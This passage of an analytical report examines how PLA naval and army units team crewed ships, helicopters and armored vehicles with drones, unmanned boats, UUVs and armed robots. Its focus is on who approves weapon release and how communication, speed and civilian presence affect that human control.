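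Two of their arguments for leaving the decision to the UUV conflict, which weakens their case. They argue that a UUV in an ambush is rarely under pressure and should prepare its attack carefully, but later that it must decide very fast because surprise depends on speed. If the first point holds, many attacks would leave time for a short exchange with a commander, at least where a buoy or cable was nearby. Poor communications are a better reason to let the UUV decide, especially far from China's coast.

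Other naval authors also give underwater vehicles more freedom, but mostly to navigate and search. *Review of multidisciplinary design optimization and development for large-scale UUVs* (Yan, Zhang and Xu, 2026) treats autonomous control with poor sensing and communication as a key problem for large UUVs. *潜艇与UUV协同作战发展现状及关键技术* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2021), a review of submarines working with UUVs, lists autonomous decisions under "poor and weak information" among the technologies the navy needs. Neither "autonomous control" nor "autonomous decisions" necessarily includes launching a torpedo. Qiu and colleagues are more cautious. They agree that weak links make it hard to know what an underwater vehicle is doing, but they write that unmanned systems at sea can't fully carry out missions alone, so people will have to command them and intervene for some time. They recommend moving in stages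 from fewer people to none.

### Merchant ships and other people's boats

A warship near a major port may have dozens of merchant and fishing vessels on its radar at once, whereas a fighter crew over a battlefield might only occasionally meet an airliner. Large merchant ships broadcast their name, position and course by radio, which makes most of them easy to identify. But a crew can switch off or fake the broadcast, and many small boats don't carry the equipment.

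Identifying ships is harder for a UUV, which can't receive these broadcasts while submerged and has to judge a ship by its sound or put up an antenna. The channel ambush that Ma and colleagues propose would be especially difficult against surface ships, since warships and freighters use the same water. They write mainly about attacking submarines, where civilians are a much smaller concern, but the UUV would still have to identify a submarine's nationality because several countries' submarines may pass through the same channel. They list judging the nature of the target among the conditions for a torpedo attack, but they don't explain how to tell a neutral submarine from an enemy one.

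In *Defense Strategy for Suicide Unmanned Surface Vessels Based on Sea and Air Unmanned Clusters*, Sun (2024) responds to the small, fast explosive boats used in the war between Russia and Ukraine. He proposes a defense in which cheap unmanned boats and drones would watch an area, quickly confirm suspicious contacts and strike as soon as they find an attacker. His abstract describes the defense as "autonomously managed" and doesn't mention a person who confirms the contact or approves the strike. Sun works at the Jiangsu Automation Research Institute, after which the JARI series of armed boats is named.

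Speed alone doesn't justify leaving out the officer who approves attacks. An explosive boat approaching at 40 knots needs about eight minutes to cover 10 kilometers, which is enough time for the officer to look at pictures of one boat, and probably several. If the defenders notice it only at 2 kilometers, they have about a minute and a half, and an attack by twenty boats would leave a few seconds for each. The officer could then approve attacks on everything inside a marked area, but only if it contained no fishing boats.

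*Analysis on the Combat Mode of Small Unmanned Surface Vehicle Swarm in Mosaic Warfare* (2021), from the Naval University of Engineering, plans formations, equipment and procedures for three uses of small unmanned boats: air and missile defense, secret reconnaissance before a landing, and "self-defense counterattack" while protecting China's maritime rights. Fishing boats would be hard to exclude from the third mission. A dispute over a reef may involve coast guard ships, fishing boats and warships, and a counterattack is lawful only if someone has attacked first. A sensor can register a collision or a shot, but deciding whether a fishing boat rammed a Chinese vessel on purpose takes the kind of judgment that most writers covered in this report still want people to make.

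### Command structures for groups of boats

The Naval University of Engineering study divides its boats into groups with layers of control, much like the hierarchical coordination described in writing about aircraft. According to the abstract, this structure is flexible and robust and keeps the communication load light. As with aircraft, the lighter load also means that an officer who has to approve an attack sees less of the target.

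In *Development Overview and Inspiration of Collaborative Application of Heterogeneous Unmanned Clusters at Sea*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead recommend swarms without a center, which have no lead boat for the enemy to sink. Such swarms also have no obvious point for receiving an approval, so designers would have to ensure that any order or cancellation reaching one boat reached all of them. Sun's team, mostly from the Naval Research Institute, also wants to combine what crewed and unmanned platforms detect. A destroyer's crew could then compare an unmanned boat's report with data from their own sensors before deciding.

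*Maritime Manned/unmanned Collaborative Systems and Key Technologies*, a 2024 survey, lists two conflicts among the problems that hold back naval teams. One is between a system's autonomy and people's ability to control it, and the other is between smarter systems and the limits that the sea imposes.

Most experiments with measured results concern movement. In *Autonomous cooperation of USV swarms via large-small language model collaboration*, language models steer a swarm of unmanned boats around moving obstacles. Three small models each generate a proposed decision, and a larger model checks the proposals and selects the best. The method cut the time per decision from 3.45 seconds to 1.53, with a success rate of 98.8 percent. A boat moving at 15 meters per second would therefore travel about 23 meters during each decision instead of about 52. The study is more realistic on this point than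 the Beihang air combat simulation, which did not account for this kind of delay.

A 98.8 percent success rate still means about 12 failures in 1,000 tasks. Designers can make obstacle avoidance safer by adding an emergency stop or a wider safety distance. No similar safeguard can help once a missile has hit the wrong ship, which is a good reason not to assume that the result for steering also applies to weapon release.

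### The GJ-21, the *Sichuan* and the armed boats

The navy's most prominent unmanned aircraft is the GJ-21, a version of the GJ-11 stealth drone adapted for ships. It appeared in the September 2025 parade. Global Times reported that in late October 2026 it took off from and landed on the *Sichuan*, a Type 076 amphibious assault ship. The flight is solid evidence that the drone can operate from a large ship, and landing on a moving deck is one of the hardest parts of flying at sea. The report doesn't mention a crewed partner or a weapon, or say who controlled the drone.

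People in a control room on the *Sichuan* could fly the GJ-21, as the GJ-11's operators do from their cabin. By the formula above, an antenna 30 meters up could reach a drone flying at 10,000 meters from up to about 435 kilometers away. If the drone dropped to 100 meters to hide from enemy radar, direct contact would end at about 64 kilometers. The ship would then need a satellite or a relay aircraft to approve a strike. Alternatively, the pilot of a nearby carrier fighter could take over and give the approval, which is close to what the commentator Wei Dongxu imagines for the J-15T and J-35.

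Shipborne unmanned helicopters also appeared in the 2025 parade. They could be useful to a destroyer's crew because they can take off from a small deck, fly to an unidentified ship and send back pictures before anyone decides to shoot. Xu, Pan and Wu describe the closest demonstration in the Chinese literature, an American test in May 2014 in which an MQ-8B unmanned helicopter flew with a crewed MH-60 and the two shared what they detected.

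The JARI-USV, a small combat boat from the state-owned China State Shipbuilding Corporation, can observe its surroundings and attack targets, according to Qiu and colleagues. They cite it as an example of a multi-role Chinese boat but don't describe it firing for a crewed warship. In the best Chinese trial they cite, held in 2018 without weapons, the Shenyang Institute of Automation and other organizations used unmanned systems in the air and on the sea to follow a small, fast target and collect evidence about it over weak communication links. Qiu's team calls it the first Chinese test of its kind. In 2023, they judged that China's work across air, surface and underwater vehicles had only demonstrated networking and simple task decisions.

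Two Taiwanese researchers see faster progress under water. In *Assessing the Progress of China's Underwater Warfare*, published in Taiwan's navy journal, Lo and Chen (2026) judge that China has moved from testing unmanned underwater vehicles (UUVs) to deploying them for operations. Lo and Chen focus mainly on gathering intelligence and sealing off sea areas. A UUV can gather intelligence for months without anyone having to decide whether it may fire. But if the navy used torpedo-armed UUVs to seal off a strait, it would have to decide before they left port what they may attack when nobody can reach them.

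## How PLA ground units and helicopters work with unmanned partners

The army's unmanned partners usually work much closer to their operators than the navy's underwater vehicles do. A robot in a street may be a few hundred meters from its operator, and a scouting drone may be a few tens of kilometers from its brigade. Radio can cover both distances, though hills, buildings and jammers may block the signal.

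In the simplest army team, a drone scouts for a brigade and officers decide how to respond to what it finds. Narang (2025), an Indian brigadier, traces the PLA's use of drones from the theater command down to the combined-arms battalion, so even a fairly junior commander may have drones available. A drone can also mark a target with a laser for a crewed attack helicopter. Soldiers in or near an armored vehicle can direct small drones and robots, some of them armed.

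### A drone guides a helicopter's missile

An attack helicopter searching for its own target must rise high enough to see it, which also lets enemy air defenses see the helicopter. A drone several thousand meters up can search while the helicopter stays low.

The PLA announced one test of this idea on November 18, 2020. Boquet's *China : a UAV guides a helicopter-led strike* identifies the unit as the aviation brigade of the 71st Group Army. DefenseMirror's *Chinese Army Uses Drones to Guide Helicopter Missile Strike* (2020) reports that a drone guided a helicopter's missiles to targets at sea in dense fog. Pilots previously had to find such targets by eye, but with the drone's help they only had to press the launch button.

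An aviation brigade of the same group army used several Z-19 attack helicopters in a later drill over the Yellow Sea. MilitaryLeak (2021) and DefenseMirror's *China Demos Drone guided Helicopter launched Missile Attack on Maritime Targets* describe the sequence:

1. Troops launch reconnaissance drones from the ground.
2. The drones detect, identify and track targets at sea.
3. They send the data to a command center.
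4. The helicopters receive orders, take off and fly toward the targets at low altitude.
5. Once in range, the pilots launch their missiles on the drones' guidance, without seeing the targets themselves.
6. The helicopters can leave immediately.

The helicopter crews fire, but the command center has the drones' data and appears to decide whether to attack. A pilot could still refuse to fire but would usually have little basis for questioning the target, like a fighter crew relying on a drone's track. Warrior Maven quotes a CCTV report of the same arrangement, in which a KVD-001 drone sent target data to a control center before helicopters attacked.

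The 80th Group Army's helicopter brigade has its own drone company, so one brigade commander can direct both the drone that marks a target and the helicopter that shoots at it. To mark a target with a laser, the drone points a beam of coded pulses at it. The helicopter's crew sets the missile to detect that code and launches it toward the area, and the missile homes in on the reflected light. The drone has to keep the beam on the target until the missile hits, which takes about 27 seconds if the missile averages 300 meters per second and the target is 8 kilometers from the helicopter.

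During most of those 27 seconds, the drone's controller can still abort the attack by moving the beam onto empty ground. The helicopter crew can't do this without the controller's help. Release authority and the power to abort can therefore belong to different people, who need to agree beforehand on who may order the beam moved. A tracking mistake after launch can also change what the missile hits, as it can when a drone guides a fighter's missile.

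Fog scatters laser light, so the drone in the 2020 drill may have flown close to its targets or guided the missiles by some other means. Either way, the drone guided missiles that another platform fired. 張琨杰's *無人機與陸航遂行國土防衛作戰之研究*, a Taiwanese study of drones and army helicopters, calls this arrangement "A fires, B guides" and reports that the PLA tested it in 2021. In March of that year, the PLA also tested an unmanned helicopter working with a crewed one.

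### When the helicopter crew directs the drone

Another exercise gave the helicopter crew more control. The National Interest's *China Is Pairing Attack Helicopters And Armed Drones (The Results Are Deadly)* quotes a PLA Daily report in which crews from a brigade of the 79th Group Army sent commands from the cabin to a reconnaissance drone 100 meters away. The drone kept changing its flight attitude and sent battlefield information to a control panel in the helicopter. The crew apparently controlled the drone's tasks and perhaps its steering.

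*美陆军直升机/无人机协同作战研究进展分析*, a Chinese study of how the US Army teams helicopters with drones, calls the drone the helicopter's "eyes" and "fist" and the crewed helicopter an airborne command node. A drone used for attack would need permission to strike, and the helicopter crew would be the obvious people to give it.

Chinese state television may have shown a step in this direction on August 12, 2026, when it broadcast a Z-19 flying in close formation with drones that can scout and strike. MiGFlug's *China Flies a Gunship With a Robot Pack* (2026) presents the drones as controllable by the crew, but a ground station could have flown them, as with the GJ-11 beside the J-20. The Z-19 does at least have a second crew member, like the J-20S.

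The live firing reported in June 2026 followed the older pattern. China Military Online's *PLA Army helicopters in live-fire shooting training* (2026) described drones that guided helicopters in real time and assessed the damage afterwards, while the helicopters did the shooting.

The army can also strike with a drone alone. It began receiving the armed KVD002 in 2023, according to Kadidal's *Chinese PLAGF operationalises KVD002 UCAV*, and CCTV showed one hitting a small naval vessel on July 31, 2026. A week later, China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026) showed army drones scouting and attacking an unmanned boat, possibly in the same exercise. An army commander with such drones can have their operators attack some distant targets without sending a helicopter.

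### Armored vehicles that carry drones or direct robots

The Type 100 tank and a support vehicle built on the same body first appeared at the September 2025 parade. The support vehicle has a 30 mm cannon in an unmanned turret, and its three soldiers wear visors that show their surroundings and data from the vehicle. According to The Tribune, each vehicle carries a reconnaissance drone and perhaps loitering munitions, drones that circle before diving into a target. Their operator sits in the rear and may also be able to control ground robots. Narang traces the parade's tracked formation to heavy brigades of the 71st and 82nd Group Armies. The 71st, which has experience with drone-guided helicopters, therefore also has some access to the new vehicles.

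A vehicle's drone lets the crew look behind a hill before driving around it. DefenseMirror's *PLA’s Type 99, Type 100 New-Gen Tanks Make Debut* says the drone can also detect ambushes and potentially carry out suicide attacks. In a suicide attack, an operator who can still recall the drone makes the final decision to strike just before it dives. If the drone can start that dive by itself, the operator has to decide before launch what it may hit.

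The crew may also fire at targets that another unit's drone has found. Army Recognition's *China says new Type 100 tank may strike targets* (2025) reports that Type 100 crews have trained with a network that connects them to aircraft, artillery and electronic warfare units. Much like the Z-19 pilots, a tank commander who fires at a target beyond the horizon has only someone else's description of it.

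The clearest example of a crewed vehicle directing an armed robot comes from Norinco, China's largest maker of land weapons. Its VU-T10 is a tracked robot about 3.8 meters long. Mandal, in *China's Norinco conducts VU-T10 UGV trials*, writes that the robot's remote control station is on a command vehicle and that company footage shows the robot firing a 30 mm cannon. An operator in that vehicle could drive the robot and fire its gun, which would keep a human in the loop in the strict Chinese sense. But a company trial isn't evidence that army units work this way.

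### Robot wolves that wait for permission

Chinese media call the army's four-legged combat robots "robot wolves". Pandaily's *China’s 80th Victory Day Parade Showcases “Machine Wolf” and Advanced Arsenal* describes a unit as a carrier or control vehicle with several robots, of which one leads reconnaissance, another shoots and another carries supplies.

Norinco is unusually explicit that its robotic wolves need human permission to fire. In Asia News Network's *China's robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* (2026), a China Daily article, the robots map their surroundings, plan routes and avoid obstacles by themselves. They can carry rifles, grenade launchers or small missiles. After locking on to a target, they send information to their human controllers and wait for approval to fire. The controllers therefore approve a target that the robot has already found, the same order as in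 the Beihang air combat simulation.

EMSNow similarly reports that the robots can identify and target things autonomously but need a person to confirm a strike. Soldiers can control them by voice, with a special glove, or with a stick mounted on a rifle. These accounts are good evidence of how the maker and Chinese media present the robots but weaker evidence of PLA rules, especially since Norinco is selling the robots abroad and has a reason to reassure customers.

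Army drills show how the robots might be used. In July 2025, DefenseMirror's *China Reveals Robot Wolves* (2025) reported on an exercise in which rifle-armed robots joined two motorized infantry companies of the 76th Group Army. FDD's *State Television Shows Chinese Military Using LiDAR-Equipped Robotic “Wolves” During Amphibious Assault* (2025) describes a landing exercise that October, apparently by a company of the 72nd Group Army, in which remote-controlled robot wolves crossed sand and obstacles and fired to suppress the defenders. In another clip, a wolf led soldiers down a road, apparently finding its own way with laser sensors, and later gave covering fire.

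The landing footage fits a division in which the robot may move by itself while a person controls its gun. But suppressing fire fits the "lock on, then ask" sequence poorly. It is meant to keep people from raising their heads, so the shooter often aims at a trench or window without seeing anyone there. The handler would probably approve fire on a position for a minute or two and then stop it. The handler would have to notice if a defender tried to surrender during that time.

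CGTN's *Chinese army tests human-unmanned team tactics in urban warfare drill* (2026) reports that drones and robots led the breaching and assault during an April drill in a mock city. In August, China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) showed soldiers training with robot dogs and drones. Neither account identifies who approved fire.

In October 2026, Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Шаг к автономной "стае"* (2026) described a company video of a robot dog climbing out of an infantry fighting vehicle without a soldier's help. In December, CCTV showed a humanoid robot working with three robot wolves. 24 Kanal's *Повзає та повторює рухи людини* (2026) reports that the humanoid copies its operator's movements and isn't fully autonomous. This gives the operator much closer control than over a robot wolf.

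### Does being close make approval easier to keep?

Command is probably simpler when army helicopters team with drones than when air force fighters do. According to the Strategic Studies Institute of the US Army War College, every group army has had its own aviation or air assault brigade since 2017, and the army's own guides direct its helicopters. The PLA is still working out how ground brigades should control air force aircraft. An army commander with helicopters and drones in one brigade can issue a single order setting out who approves a shot. A J-20S crew may have to borrow a drone from a unit like the one at Hotan, which, Janes assesses, reports directly to the Central Military Commission.

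Short distances also make a handler's link to a robot harder to jam. In open ground, the robot receives a signal from a handler 300 meters away about 1,100 times as strongly as one of equal power from a jammer 10 kilometers away. The enemy can use a more powerful jammer or bring one closer, and walls can block the handler's signal, but the handler starts with a considerable advantage over a fighter crew 60 kilometers from its drone.

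The answer is less clear for armed robots in a city. An enemy soldier may appear in a doorway for three seconds, and a handler who needs five seconds to study the picture will be too late. The handler may also be under fire, with a rifle to use and several robots to watch, and so face the overloaded commander's problem in a more dangerous place. Civilians are likely to be nearby too. The army can easily get a request to the handler, but the handler has little time to answer it well.

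Commanders will also want to move handlers back. Bai and Xie, the army academics who wrote on the day of the parade, value automation partly because it keeps soldiers out of danger. A handler two streets away is safer but has to judge a doorway through the robot's camera instead of seeing it directly.

### Untrained operators and missing regulations

PLA complaints about teaming include untrained drone operators and missing regulations. The PLA Daily report on the 79th Group Army warns that integrating new combat forces has brought added challenges, which The National Interest reads as a sign of reservations among field commanders. In November 2020, the 71st Group Army's brigade considered communication and data sharing its biggest difficulty. It needed technicians from the drone's manufacturer to set up a direct link with the helicopter, and its pilots and drone controllers had to train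 together more intensively.

Training has continued since then. The brigade's 2021 drill involved several helicopters, and by 2026 army units were using drones to guide live fire and robots to lead assaults. When CCTV showed 13 KVD002 drones at one base in July 2026, Global Times took the footage as a sign that the aircraft had reached "full combat and support capabilities". As a state newspaper, it has reason to overstate their readiness, but the army must have trained a fair number of operators to fly this many armed drones.

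Regulations show less sign of progress. Reports on the 2025 and 2026 drills describe equipment and tactics but mention no new rules for approving fire. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control's 2025 standard doesn't fill the gap. A brigade can teach its pilots and drone controllers its own procedure, but a helicopter crew working with another brigade's drone needs to know that both units use the same laser codes and words for "stop".
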